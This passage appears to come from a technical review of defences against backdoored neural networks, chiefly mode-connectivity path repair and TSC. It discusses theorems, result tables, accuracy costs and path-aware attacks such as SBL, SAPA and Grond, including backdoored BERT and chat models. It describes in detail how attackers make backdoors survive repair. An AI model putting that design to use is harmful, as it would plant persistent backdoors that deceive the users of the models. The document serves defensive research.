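The two-neuron network described earlier shows why the misalignment matters. For x = 3, it gave an output of 6 without the trigger and 46 with it, and the attack needed an output above 20. If we mix the network with its reordered copy at t = 0.4, before training the bend, the hidden weights become (0.2, −0.2) and the output weights (0.8, 0.2). The outputs fall to 0.48 without the trigger and 3.68 with it. The backdoor no longer works, but the output on clean input is also wrong, so the clean loss is high and training has to move the bend.

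The same example shows how TSC could fail. If clean training restores the output of 6 for x = 3, the network again doubles every positive input, and the triggered input of 23 again gives 46. Clean training restores this backdoor along with the ordinary task because both use the same computation. TSC depends on the backdoor having at least some computation of its own, which training on clean images does not restore.

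The second curve is meant to recover clean accuracy. One endpoint is the suspect network, with its backdoor intact, but the curve need not undo the first stage because the other endpoint has already lost much of the backdoor. The two endpoints are also close enough on clean data for the points between them to work well. Peng and colleagues found that one round was not enough, and each new round starts from a network with a weaker backdoor.

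### What the theorem proves

Peng and colleagues support the method with a theorem about three trained networks, A, B and C. Let M_l(A, B) measure how far apart the features of A and B are at layer l on some dataset. The theorem compares a curve from A to B with a curve from A to C under these conditions:

- At every layer, M_l(A, B) ≤ M_l(A, C), so B matches A at least as well as C does.
- B and C have weights of equal size in each layer.
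- The trained deviations δ of the two curves also have equal size in each layer.

The theorem then gives an upper bound on the average loss along each curve, and the bound for the curve to B is no higher than the bound for the curve to C. If C is a misaligned copy of B, misalignment therefore raises the bound or leaves it unchanged.

The proof follows an input x through the network one layer at a time. In the first layer, the features at point t on the curve from A to B differ from those of A by at most:

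t·M₁(A, B) + 2t(1−t)·‖δ₁‖·‖x‖

Here δ₁ is the first layer's part of δ. When the deviations have equal size, the last term is the same for both curves, so the bound is larger for the worse-matched pair. The proof extends this difference through the later layers to the loss, assuming that neither the activation function nor the loss magnifies a change by more than a fixed factor.

A curve with a higher upper bound on its triggered loss can still have a low triggered loss. If one curve's triggered loss is at most 1 and another's is at most 5, the second could still have a triggered loss of 0.1, and the attack would work. The bound may also be far above the true loss here, because the proof adds the sizes of the changes due to the endpoint mismatch and to δ as if they always acted in the same direction. But the bend is trained to make these changes cancel, which is how Garipov and colleagues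 could join badly mismatched networks by a path with low loss throughout.

The theorem also treats clean and triggered data alike. Applied to clean images, it gives a higher bound on the clean loss of the misaligned curve, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge when they explain why a second stage is necessary. The theorem does not imply that the clean loss will fall while the triggered loss stays high. The argument for that relies on training with only clean images, which is not one of the theorem's conditions.

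The assumption of equal deviations is also doubtful, because a bend between two aligned networks hardly needs to move, while one between misaligned networks must move a long way. Peng and colleagues do not report how large the deviations are. This may not matter much for the first stage, since a larger δ on the misaligned curve would raise its bound further and leave the ranking unchanged.

The assumption matters more for the second stage, where Peng and colleagues compare their second curve with a hypothetical one whose far endpoint still has the backdoor. They conclude that their curve has the higher bound on triggered loss. Without the assumption, either curve could have the higher bound, because it is hard to say which curve's bend would move further. The theorem also covers only plain feedforward networks, while most of their experiments used ResNets, which have connections that skip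 layers.

### What the experiments add

The evidence that misalignment raises the triggered loss therefore comes from experiments. In the SSBA example, the triggered loss rose sharply along the first-stage curve but stayed low on the path to the fine-tuned copy.

On CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet100, TSC reduced the success rate of every supervised attack that Peng and colleagues tested to below 15%. These attacks included SBL and SAPA, which make backdoors harder to remove, and versions of other attacks adapted to TSC. For the nine attacks in the ResNet18 table, success rates after TSC ranged from 1.3% to 14.5%. On ImageNet100, BadNet's success rate was 0.2% after TSC, compared with 99.7% after path repair. With two rounds and t = 0.25, TSC also reduced BadEncoder's success rate to at most 10.3% on the SimCLR encoders and at most 5.3% on CLIP.

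The 15% threshold is loose. Narcissus still succeeded 14.5% of the time on CIFAR-10, and Blended 12.6% on ImageNet100 at the lower poisoning rate. A clean network should rarely pick the target out of a hundred classes, so 12.6% is a noticeable remnant of the backdoor. TSC also lowers clean accuracy somewhat, usually more than path repair does.

Path repair had one curve of 200 epochs while TSC had six, so some of TSC's improvement could come from repeated training on clean data. The first round for the SSBA network is a fairer comparison because path repair and the first stage of TSC each had one curve of the same length. Attack success fell faster towards the middle of TSC's misaligned curve than on path repair's curve, but so did clean accuracy. On TSC's second curve, attack success was still well below path repair's, and the loss of accuracy was more moderate.

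This supports the claim that distant endpoints help. To measure how much they help, someone would have to run path repair six times in a row, each time starting from the last repaired network and fine-tuning a new copy of it. Testing a strongly fine-tuned endpoint would also be useful, since the slight fine-tuning may have put path repair at a disadvantage.

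## Accuracy lost at the repaired point, and how that point is chosen

Path repair produces a curve of networks, and the defender has to keep one. A defender who doesn't have the trigger can use only clean accuracy to choose a point on the curve and to judge whether the repair worked.

### How accuracy depends on clean data and position

Zhao and colleagues used 2,500 clean images to reach the 88% clean accuracy they reported for a repaired VGG network at t = 0.1. At the same point, accuracy was 83% with 1,000 images, 80% with 500, 77% with 250 and 63% with 50. Attack success never rose above 3.3%, so using fewer clean images reduced accuracy but hardly weakened protection. On photographs of house numbers, however, reducing the number of clean images from 2,500 to 50 lowered a repaired ResNet's accuracy from 96% to 82% and raised attack success from 2.5% to 16%.

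Position on the curve matters as much as the amount of data. Zhao and colleagues trained ten curves between backdoored ResNets for each amount of data, varying the starting point and the learning rate. Average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was:

| Clean images | t = 0.2 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 87.0% | 80.5% | 78.8% | 85.4% |
| 1,000 | 83.0% | 73.5% | 71.6% | 81.8% |
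| 500 | 80.4% | 67.7% | 64.8% | 78.8% |
| 250 | 78.4% | 62.1% | 58.8% | 76.8% |
| 50 | 69.0% | 40.5% | 36.9% | 64.0% |

Average attack success was between 0.8% and 3.2% in all twenty cases. Moving from t = 0.2 to t = 0.4 therefore gave almost no extra protection, but it lowered accuracy by 6.5 points with 2,500 images and by 28.5 points with 50.

Zhao and colleagues explain that networks near the middle of the path are the least accurate because they are farthest from both endpoints. Accuracy also fell near the middle when they connected two unpoisoned VGG networks, by up to 5 points with 2,500 images and up to 10 with 1,000. So the loss comes from training a path on little data, whether or not there is a backdoor.

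Distance can't be the whole explanation, because Garipov and colleagues found nearly constant accuracy along paths that they had trained on plenty of data. The network also depends more on the bend towards the middle of the path, because the bend's deviation δ has a coefficient of 2t(1−t) in the formula for the curve, which is 0.32 at t = 0.2 and 0.48 at t = 0.4. In the last row of the table, δ was trained on only 50 images, whereas the endpoints had been trained on tens of thousands.

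### A rule for choosing the point

Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing a point where clean accuracy is a set amount below the endpoint's: 6 points if the defender can measure accuracy on a full test set. They based this figure on their own curves, where they judged such a drop enough to eliminate every attack they had tried.

A defender with only a small clean set has to use it for both training and testing. Zhao and colleagues recommend cross-validation and tried it with five groups of images. The defender trains a curve on four groups, measures accuracy along it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been the test set. Because these estimates are noisier, they raise the allowed drop in accuracy to 10 points.

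They also advise against using this procedure with only 50 images, and arithmetic supports that advice. Each group would contain ten images, so one extra mistake would lower that group's accuracy by the full 10 points. An accuracy of about 70% measured over all 50 images would still have a standard error of 6 or 7 points. With 250 images, the standard error would be just under 3 points.

The 6-point version has a different problem, because someone with thousands of labelled test images could use most of them to train the curve instead. In the table above, going from 250 to 2,500 training images raised accuracy at t = 0.2 by almost 9 points, more than the drop the rule allows.

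The rule can be tested on Zhao and colleagues' VGG networks, starting from the endpoint with 85% clean accuracy. With 2,500 images, accuracy at t = 0.1 was 88% and the attack had already failed. A defender following the rule would continue to a point with 79% accuracy, losing nine points for no real benefit. The rule fits better with 500 images, where accuracy at t = 0.1 was 5 points below the endpoint's and attack success was 1.5%.

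With 50 images, the defender would probably stop too early. Accuracy at t = 0.1 was 22 points below the endpoint's. If it fell steadily, the defender would reach a 6-point drop at about t = 0.03 and a 10-point drop at about t = 0.05. At those points, the coefficient of δ is between a third and a half of its value at t = 0.1, so the backdoor might still work. The house-number ResNet gives more direct evidence. With 50 images, its accuracy at t = 0.2 was almost 13 points below the endpoint's, but the attack still succeeded 16% of the time. Either threshold would have stopped the defender at a smaller t, where attack success was probably higher.

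### Why clean accuracy does not reveal failure

Zhao and colleagues set their thresholds using white-block triggers and an attack that alters the weights so that the network misclassifies four chosen images. Peng and colleagues later tried path repair on many other attacks, and five of their results show how loosely clean accuracy is related to removal:

| Network and attack | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success after |
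|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, WaNet (10% poisoned) | 90.6% | 93.1% | 0.7% |
| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, Blended (5% poisoned) | 93.7% | 93.2% | 99.0% |
| SimCLR encoder, traffic signs | 81.1% | 75.5% | 0.5% |
| SimCLR encoder, house numbers | 63.1% | 57.4% | 65.6% |
| CLIP used directly on CIFAR-10 | 70.0% | 62.5% | 99.1% |

The two SimCLR encoders lost almost the same amount of accuracy, but the repair worked on one and mostly failed on the other. CLIP lost more than 6 points, so a defender using the full-test-set threshold would have stopped there, with the backdoor still intact.

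On the Blended network, the defender would probably find no point that satisfied the rule. Accuracy fell by only half a percentage point at t = 0.4, near the middle of the curve. A curve this flat should make a defender suspicious, because it may mean that clean training hardly moved the bend. But the lack of a drop doesn't prove that the repair failed, since accuracy rose on the WaNet network and the backdoor still disappeared.

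A threshold that suits one trigger is therefore unlikely to suit another. Clean accuracy measures how much a repair disturbs the ordinary task, and backdoors differ in how much disturbance they survive. The same backdoor can also survive one kind of disturbance but not another. In VGG, path repair removed the white-block backdoor without reducing accuracy, whereas random noise ruined accuracy and left the backdoor working.

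Choosing between methods by clean accuracy can be even worse. Zhao and colleagues also pruned about 60% of the VGG network's parameters and then retrained it on the clean images. With 50 images, the pruned network kept 81% accuracy, compared with 63% for path repair, but the attack still succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 2.5% after path repair.

A defender could plant a known backdoor in the suspect network and move along the curve until that backdoor stopped working. This would give the defender an attack success rate to measure, but it might be misleading, because in Peng and colleagues' tests the value of t that mostly removed the white-square backdoor left the Blended backdoor intact.

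Peng and colleagues avoid the accuracy threshold in their own method, TSC, by fixing its settings in advance. For classifiers, they chose t and the number of rounds from results averaged over twelve known attacks on CIFAR-10. Moving t closer to 0.5 or adding rounds removed more of the backdoors but lowered clean accuracy, and they recommend higher values to cautious defenders. These settings have a broader basis than the 6-point rule, though a defender could still need stronger settings against a new attack.

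### The price of removal

Among the classifiers, TSC reduced accuracy most on ImageNet100 with the Blended attack at a 1% poisoning rate. The table compares TSC with other defences on the same network. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network in a way that favours flat regions of the loss, while I-BAU and SAU train it to resist disturbances that act like triggers.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
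|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | 98.0% |
| Path repair | 85.0% | 97.6% |
| FT-SAM | 83.9% | 82.0% |
| Fine-Pruning | 83.4% | 69.2% |
| TSC | 75.9% | 6.4% |
| I-BAU | 73.1% | 61.3% |
| SAU | 69.2% | 0.5% |

The two defences that worked lowered accuracy by 9 and 16 points. I-BAU lowered it by almost 12 points, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time, so a large loss of accuracy doesn't show that a defence has worked. TSC lowered accuracy less on easier datasets, by at most 5 points on CIFAR-10 and less than 2 on the traffic signs of GTSRB.

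The cost can be much higher for a general-purpose model. Peng and colleagues repaired CLIP using MS-COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs, and then tested it on several datasets without further training:

| Dataset | Before TSC | After TSC |
|---|---|---|
| VOC 2007 (everyday objects) | 71.2% | 75.1% |
| STL10 (objects and animals) | 94.1% | 90.3% |
| Food101 (dishes) | 67.7% | 61.7% |
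| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 29.9% | 17.2% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 70.0% | 41.6% |

Peng and colleagues suggest that the model improved on VOC 2007 because its pictures resemble those in MS-COCO, and that the model lost features needed for CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. If so, a defender who tested the repaired model only on pictures like those used for the repair could miss a 28-point drop in accuracy elsewhere. When Peng and colleagues trained a new classifier on CLIP's features, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 7 points. The features therefore still held much of the information, but this would not help a user who relies on CLIP's own matching of pictures to class names.

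Defenders who cannot tell which models have backdoors also pay this price on clean ones. Peng and colleagues measured the cost for classifiers that nobody had poisoned:

| Dataset | Before repair | Path repair | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.1% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| GTSRB | 99.2% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| ImageNet100 | 84.3% | 81.5% | 81.4% |

The losses were larger for unpoisoned SimCLR encoders, at 2 to 6 points for path repair and 3 to 7 for TSC. The classifiers lost no accuracy under Neural Cleanse, which checks for a trigger before repairing and correctly found none. But checking first helps only if the check is reliable, and Neural Cleanse left the Blended network on CIFAR-10 unrepaired, with 99.6% attack success.

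Path repair lowered the accuracy of the unpoisoned ImageNet100 network by almost 3 points, yet it usually raised the accuracy of backdoored networks on the same dataset. There is no obvious reason why repair should reduce accuracy less when a network has a backdoor. Peng and colleagues describe the settings as consistent across the two sets of experiments. The difference may therefore come from variation between training runs, so the figures for clean networks are best treated as rough estimates.

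### Lost resistance to adversarial examples

A repair can also make a network more vulnerable to adversarial examples without lowering its clean accuracy. An adversarial example is an input to which an attacker has added a small disturbance, computed to make a particular network answer wrongly, and it works even on networks without a backdoor. Adversarial training protects against such examples by computing these disturbances during training and teaching the network to answer correctly despite them.

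Zhao and colleagues connected two adversarially trained VGG networks by a path, using the whole CIFAR-10 training set and the ordinary loss. They attacked nine networks along the path, changing each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The ordinary loss stayed nearly flat, but the loss on adversarial examples rose between the endpoints, so the networks on the path were less robust than either endpoint. They call this rise a robustness loss barrier. They didn't test for this barrier during a backdoor repair with few clean images, but a defender who repairs an adversarially trained network should expect to lose some robustness.

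The reason is that ordinary training controls the loss at the training images but not how quickly it rises around them. For a small disturbance r, the loss at x + r is approximately:

L(x + r) ≈ L(x) + gᵀr + ½ rᵀHr

Here g and H are the gradient and the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, and H describes the curvature. Two networks can have the same L(x) but differ in the other terms. Zhao and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples closely followed the largest eigenvalue of H along the path.

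They also give a proof of this relationship, but one of its assumptions is too strong. The proof assumes that every network on the path has the same ordinary loss at a given input, then differentiates that equality with respect to the input. This is valid only if the equality also holds for nearby inputs, but then the networks would have the same loss on slightly disturbed inputs too, and there would be no barrier. The measured correlation is therefore better evidence for the relationship than the proof.

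The barrier between two robust networks disappeared when Zhao and colleagues trained the bend θ on adversarial examples. The new objective was:

minimise over θ: the mean over t of [ max over ‖r‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(φ(t), x + r) ]

Each training step now includes a search for the disturbance that most increases the loss of the network φ(t), which makes training much slower. The method also left a barrier between a robust network and an ordinary one. This could affect a defender who has one robust model and fine-tunes a copy to get the second endpoint, because ordinary fine-tuning may make the copy less robust. Fine-tuning the copy on adversarial examples would probably be safer.

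*Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* (Tatro, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports that neuron alignment can also greatly reduce the barrier between two robust networks. *Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) searches between two trained networks for a path of models that resist several kinds of disturbance. TSC first deliberately misaligns the endpoints, so it might reduce robustness more than ordinary path repair does, but Peng and colleagues evaluated it only on clean accuracy and attack success. A defender can check for a loss of robustness using adversarial examples, which can be computed without knowing the trigger.

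### Averaged language models

Averaging usually reduces accuracy much less when the models share a base and a task. Arora and colleagues merged six BERT models at a time and compared the clean accuracy of each merge with the average for the backdoored models. Accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5% on offensive tweets and from 94.4% to 94.5% on news topics, but fell from 89.5% to 88.9% on matching questions with answers.

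With plain averaging, the defender chooses the number of partners instead of t, and clean accuracy is no better a guide to this choice. Clean accuracy was between 92.7% and 93.1% in all of Arora and colleagues' merges of models trained on SST-2 film reviews, while attack success fell steeply as the number of partners grew. Extra partners reduced accuracy very little in these tests, so a defender had no reason to use only one.

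Clean accuracy covers nearly everything a user wants from a sentiment classifier, but a chat model has many abilities and also has to refuse harmful requests. Merging can weaken those refusals even on prompts without a trigger, as it did in Chen and colleagues' full-strength merge of seven models. That merge included an attacker's model, so it is weak evidence about plain averaging of clean models. Still, a defender can test refusals before and after any merge without knowing the trigger. CLIP's losses on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs are a reason to test other abilities too, especially those the repair data did not cover.

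## Attackers who prepare the whole path

An attacker who has read the papers on path repair knows nearly everything the defender will do, and can train a backdoor with the repair in mind. BadMerging does this for averaging.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Zhao and colleagues assume the attacker knows that the defender will use path repair and which loss the defender will minimise, but cannot tamper with the defender's clean data. An attacker who publishes several versions of a model may supply both endpoints of the path. If the defender finds the second network elsewhere, or makes it by fine-tuning a copy of the first, the attacker supplies only one.

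The defender benefits from acting after the attacker. A curve depends on its two endpoints and its bend. The attacker may have trained a bend that puts the backdoor in every network on the curve, but releases only the endpoints. The defender then trains a new bend on clean data.

Let C(w₁, θ, w₂) be the average clean loss along a curve, and A(w₁, θ, w₂) the average triggered loss, which is low when the attack works. The defender's bend is:

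θ* = the θ that minimises C(w₁, θ, w₂)

For the backdoor to survive the repair, the attacker needs endpoints for which A(w₁, θ*, w₂) is low. This is hard because θ* depends on the endpoints, so the attacker would have to predict the result of the defender's training for each new pair. Training w₁, θ and w₂ together until C(w₁, θ, w₂) + A(w₁, θ, w₂) is low is much easier. But the attacker has then chosen the bend too, and a low triggered loss with that bend does not guarantee a low triggered loss with θ*. Zhao and colleagues and Peng and colleagues each tested an attacker who solves this easier problem.

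### A backdoored path between two networks

In Zhao and colleagues' test, the attacker trained two VGG networks on CIFAR-10, with the white-block trigger on 10% of the images. The attacker then trained a curve between them on the same poisoned data, adjusting the endpoints as well as the bend. The attack succeeded more than 95% of the time all along this curve. The defender received the two endpoints and trained a new curve between them on clean images.

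The repair worked on the new curve for t between about 0.25 and 0.75. The table compares the results with those for the ordinary attack on the same architecture. Each cell shows clean accuracy and then attack success. The repaired networks are the ones at t = 0.1 for the ordinary attack and t = 0.27 for the path-aware one.

| Clean images | Ordinary attack, path repair | Ordinary attack, fine-tuning | Path-aware attack, path repair | Path-aware attack, fine-tuning |
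|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88% / 1.1% | 84% / 1.5% | 90% / 3.8% | 88% / 4.1% |
| 1,000 | 83% / 0.8% | 82% / 0.9% | 87% / 2.9% | 84% / 4.6% |
| 500 | 80% / 1.5% | 78% / 0.5% | 83% / 3.6% | 82% / 4.4% |
| 250 | 77% / 3.3% | 74% / 1.9% | 81% / 4.2% | 80% / 3.9% |
| 50 | 63% / 2.5% | 46% / 2.8% | 75% / 5.6% | 69% / 5.9% |

The repair worked from about t = 0.1 to t = 0.9 against the ordinary attack, but this attack shrank that safe stretch from four fifths of the curve to half. The bend's deviation δ has a coefficient of 0.39 at t = 0.27, compared with 0.18 at t = 0.1, so the defender had to apply much more of what the bend had learned from clean data. A defender who kept the network at t = 0.1 because that point had worked against the ordinary attack would have been outside the safe stretch.

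The repaired networks also kept slightly more of the backdoor than they did after the ordinary attack. Networks that Zhao and colleagues trained from scratch on the same clean images gave the target label to 0.5% to 1.9% of triggered pictures. The repaired networks' rates were 2.4 to 3.7 percentage points higher, compared with at most 1.2 points higher after the ordinary attack.

Plain fine-tuning worked almost as well as path repair against the path-aware attack. Path repair's lead in clean accuracy shrank from four points to two with 2,500 images and from 17 points to six with 50 images, though it grew from one point to three with 1,000 images. Attack success was similar for the two methods throughout. The experiment is therefore good evidence that clean training removes this backdoor, but weak evidence that the curve itself adds protection against a prepared attacker. The white block is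 also one of the easier triggers to remove, so a path-aware attacker with a fainter trigger might do better.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test in which the attacker wrote errors directly into the weights. Every network on the curve is a weighted sum of the two endpoints and the bend, so the attacker altered all three. Networks along the attacker's curve then misclassified at least three of four chosen images. The defender's new curve removed these errors too.

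### Two nearly identical endpoints

An attacker who supplies both endpoints can more simply make them nearly the same, so that training on clean data hardly moves the bend in the path. In that case, Zhao and colleagues advise the defender to use one network and a fine-tuned copy of it as the endpoints instead.

But in later tests by Peng and colleagues, most backdoors survived that one-model version almost intact. An attacker could therefore release two similar networks to push the defender into using this weaker version. This is an inference, since neither paper reports testing such a pair.

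Training the endpoints together may bring them closer even if the attacker does not intend it. Zhao and colleagues added noise to the path-aware networks, scaled to the difference between the two endpoints. The noisy networks kept 35% to 38% clean accuracy, compared with 21% to 24% in the ordinary case. The endpoints may have been closer together, which would have made the noise smaller, or the networks may have tolerated noise better.

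If the clean loss at the midpoint suggests that the two networks share a basin, the defender would probably do better to reorder one network's neurons, as TSC does, than to fine-tune a copy, because reordering separates the networks however similar the attacker made them.

### A backdoored curve made from one network

TSC makes its own second endpoint, so the attacker can supply only one. Peng and colleagues designed an attack for this situation. The attacker makes a misaligned copy of a backdoored network, as the defender would, and trains a curve between the two on a mix of clean and poisoned data. This training updates both endpoints as well as the bend. The attacker then releases the endpoint that began as the original network.

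They converted eight existing attacks this way. The table shows attack success after TSC, at poisoning rates of 5% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on ImageNet100.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, prepared | ImageNet100, ordinary | ImageNet100, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 1.9% | 2.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| WaNet | 1.3% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| SSBA | 2.2% | 2.7% | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| SIG | 2.2% | 1.8% | 10.0% | 5.6% |
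| LC | 2.4% | 2.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| LF | 3.8% | 3.4% | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Input-aware | 5.1% | 4.9% | 1.1% | 0.8% |
| Blended | 10.5% | 7.3% | 6.4% | 9.6% |

The preparation made no clear difference. On CIFAR-10, mean attack success was 3.3% for the prepared attacks and 3.7% for the ordinary ones. On ImageNet100, it was 3.5% and 3.6%. Peng and colleagues prepared BadEncoder the same way for image encoders trained with SimCLR, and it succeeded at most 6.1% of the time after TSC.

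They conclude that TSC is robust to this attack, which is true, but an attack that gains nothing from knowing the defence is probably a weak test of it. The attack is likely weak because the attacker and the defender end up with different curves. Training moves the attacker's copy, so it is no longer an exact reordering of the released network. The defender makes a fresh copy by reordering the released network, using its activations on clean images. The two curves therefore share only one endpoint.

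Peng and colleagues' plots for the prepared BadNet attack fit this account. The triggered loss was low along the attacker's curve but much higher along the first curve the defender trained. They attribute the higher loss to training on only clean images, and add that the defender's reordering may have led to a basin the attacker had not prepared.

The prepared attacks were not tested against ordinary path repair. Most of the ordinary attacks already survived it, so an attacker had little to gain by preparing for it.

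### Backdoors in flat regions

An attacker does not have to predict the defender's curve if the backdoor survives almost any modest change to the weights. For a small change Δ to the suspect network's weights w, the triggered loss has the same kind of approximation as the loss on adversarial examples:

L(w + Δ) ≈ L(w) + gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

This time g and H are derivatives with respect to the weights. If both are small, the loss stays low whichever direction the defender moves the weights, and researchers call the region flat.

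*Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (Pham, Ta and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in an attack called SBL. The attacker first trains a backdoored network while favouring flat regions, then simulates the defender's fine-tuning on clean data while penalising changes that would make the network forget the trigger.

Pham and colleagues examined the straight line between a backdoored ResNet18 and its fine-tuned copy. Attack success fell to nearly zero by the end of the line with an ordinary BadNets backdoor, but with SBL it stayed high throughout and clean accuracy improved slightly. This is a bad case for one-model path repair, because the curve starts from a line on which the backdoor works everywhere, including both endpoints.

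He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack*, used flatness for a different purpose. Their attacker can only poison the training data, and does not know which architecture, starting weights or training method the victim will use. Their method, SAPA, looks for poisoned examples D that work even for the worst network near a trained one:

minimise over D: max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of Q(w_D + v)

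Here w_D is the weights after training on the poisoned data, v is a change to those weights of size at most ρ, and Q is the attacker's loss.

SBL was a response to fine-tuning and SAPA to uncertain training, but Peng and colleagues tested both against path repair. These are their results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10:

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Before repair | After path repair | After TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
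| BadNet | 10% | 93.9% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| BadNet | 5% | 88.7% | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| BadNet | 1% | 74.7% | 18.1% | 1.3% |
| SBL-BadNet | 10% | 95.1% | 71.0% | 0.2% |
| SBL-BadNet | 5% | 93.5% | 91.8% | 1.1% |
| SBL-BadNet | 1% | 88.6% | 86.1% | 1.9% |
| SAPA | 5% | 100% | 100% | 4.5% |
| SAPA | 1% | 100% | 100% | 7.4% |
| SAPA | 0.5% | 84.8% | 80.8% | 7.3% |

BadNet and SBL-BadNet use the same trigger, so the difference between them comes from how the attacker trained the network. At a 5% poisoning rate, SBL raised BadNet's attack success after path repair from 7.6% to 91.8%. SBL had little room to improve the Blended attack, which path repair had hardly weakened. Peng and colleagues did not test SAPA's poisoning method without its search for flatness, so there is no similar comparison for SAPA.

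A more strongly fine-tuned endpoint might have helped in some of these cases. Fine-Pruning, which included 100 epochs of fine-tuning, reduced SBL-BadNet to 1.1% at the 5% poisoning rate. But it left 31.8% at the 1% rate and 91.1% at the 10% rate, so a defender could not rely on it.

On GTSRB's traffic signs, path repair did much better against SBL-BadNet, leaving attack success at 0%, 1.4% and 21.1% for poisoning rates of 10%, 5% and 1%. Clean accuracy was only about 89% before the repair and about 97% afterwards, so training on the clean images still had errors to correct, which moved the curve. These figures need some caution because, in all six rows for SBL-BadNet and SAPA on GTSRB, the published results for I-BAU and SAU, two unrelated defences, are identical to the last decimal. That looks like a copying error, and it may have affected other numbers in the same rows.

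Path repair did not remove the backdoor from the two SBL-BadNet networks on ImageNet100, even though their clean accuracy had room to improve. It raised that accuracy from under 73% to over 82%, but the attack still succeeded 88.6% and 90.4% of the time. The repair changed the networks enough to make them more accurate, but they stayed in the region where the backdoor works. A flat region would produce this result, although ordinary BadNet also survived path repair on ImageNet100.

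TSC's success against SBL and SAPA makes sense if flatness protects a backdoor only against small changes. The approximation above does not apply to a large Δ, and a curve to a misaligned copy passes through weights far from the suspect network.

### Backdoors spread over many neurons

Pruning defences search for the neurons that carry a backdoor, so an attacker may try to leave none that stand out. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested 12 existing attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that each was ineffective against at least one defence that works on the weights. They attribute this to backdoors being concentrated in a few prominent neurons. To measure how far neuron k takes part in a backdoor, they compare its output f_k with and without the trigger:

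TAC(k) = mean over clean inputs x of ‖f_k(x) − f_k(T(x))‖

A defender cannot compute this score without the trigger, but pruning methods find many of the same neurons by other means. Xu and colleagues' own attack, Grond, repeatedly resets the most suspicious neurons during training, which forces the backdoor to spread through the network. Its trigger is a faint pattern that the attacker computes from a clean model.

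On ResNet18 with 5% of the training data poisoned, Grond's mean attack success was 91.7% after four pruning defences and 93.4% after five fine-tuning defences. BadNets averaged 33.9% and 29.8%, respectively.

Xu and colleagues evaluated 17 defences, but not path repair, TSC or weight averaging, and Peng and colleagues did not test Grond. Grond still succeeded 94.3% of the time after plain fine-tuning. Path repair with a fine-tuned copy would therefore probably fail, because both endpoints would have the backdoor.

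The outcome is harder to predict for TSC, or for path repair between two separately trained networks. Spreading the backdoor out may not matter much, because curve training does not search for suspicious neurons. The trigger could matter more. Xu and colleagues explain that its pattern is related to features networks use for ordinary pictures, so training on clean images might preserve part of the response to it. BadMerging's patch benefited from a similar weakness in clean base models. If Grond's trigger does too, an evaluation would first have to measure its success rate on clean networks.

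### How strong the evidence is

Zhao and colleagues and Peng and colleagues tested their defences against path-aware attacks they had designed themselves. Designers of a defence have less reason than outsiders to keep improving an attack that has failed. Peng and colleagues also tested path repair, which they had not designed, against SBL and SAPA, but they were comparing it with their own method.

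Neither path-aware attacker optimised the endpoints through the defender's retraining. To do so, an attacker would have to simulate the whole repair, including training the bend on clean data, and adjust the endpoints according to how much of the backdoor survived. Not having the defender's clean data is only a modest obstacle, because someone who trained the network will usually have similar data.

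The repair is also fairly predictable. Across Zhao and colleagues' ten ResNet curves with 2,500 clean images, the standard deviation at a given t was below 0.4 points for clean accuracy and below 0.5 points for attack success. They present this stability as a strength, but it also means an attacker who rehearses the repair could predict its real effect well. By contrast, a defender who merges models by module switching can draw a new random arrangement after the attacker has finished. Li and colleagues found that arrangements the attacker had not prepared for still weakened the backdoor.

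Simulating path repair exactly would take a lot of computation, because the attacker would have to train a new curve after every change to the endpoints. He et al. describe a similar problem in data poisoning, where the attacker has to anticipate the victim's training, and note that researchers generally consider an exact solution intractable for deep networks. Approximations may be enough, though. SBL simulates only fine-tuning, and SAPA considers only networks close to one the attacker has trained, yet backdoors from both survived path repair on CIFAR-10.

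Outside researchers seem to have published few path-aware attacks, if any, in 2025 and 2026. The results for SBL are probably the best available guide to what a prepared attacker could achieve against path repair with a single suspect model. The evidence on how well path repair between two separately trained networks works against a prepared backdoor attacker comes from a single experiment with one trigger, one architecture and one dataset.

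## Whether low attack success means the backdoor is gone

Most of the results so far measure how a network responded to a trigger soon after the repair. A low attack success rate can mean that the repair removed the backdoor, leaving the network no easier to attack than one that was never poisoned. It can also mean that the repair only suppressed the backdoor, so the trigger fails but much of what the network learned from the poison remains in the weights. A suppressed backdoor could return when someone fine-tunes or merges the repaired network.

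### Retraining as a test of removal

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether repaired networks still had a suppressed backdoor by teaching it to them again. On CIFAR-10, they retrained each network for 5 epochs on 1,000 images, 1 to 10 of which had the trigger and the attacker's label. A clean network learns very little of the backdoor from so few examples, so a repaired network that quickly regains high attack success probably still had much of it. The number of poisoned images has to stay small. They used five for BadNet, and ten would have significantly raised attack success even in a clean network.

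They tested five repairs this way. ANP prunes neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, FST fine-tunes the network to shift its features, and BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it. The other two were FT-SAM and I-BAU. For comparison, they also fine-tuned networks on images with the true trigger and correct labels, which a real defender could not do. These are the attack success rates for ResNet-18 at a 5% poisoning rate. The first column is a mean over the four attacks, and the others give the rates after retraining.

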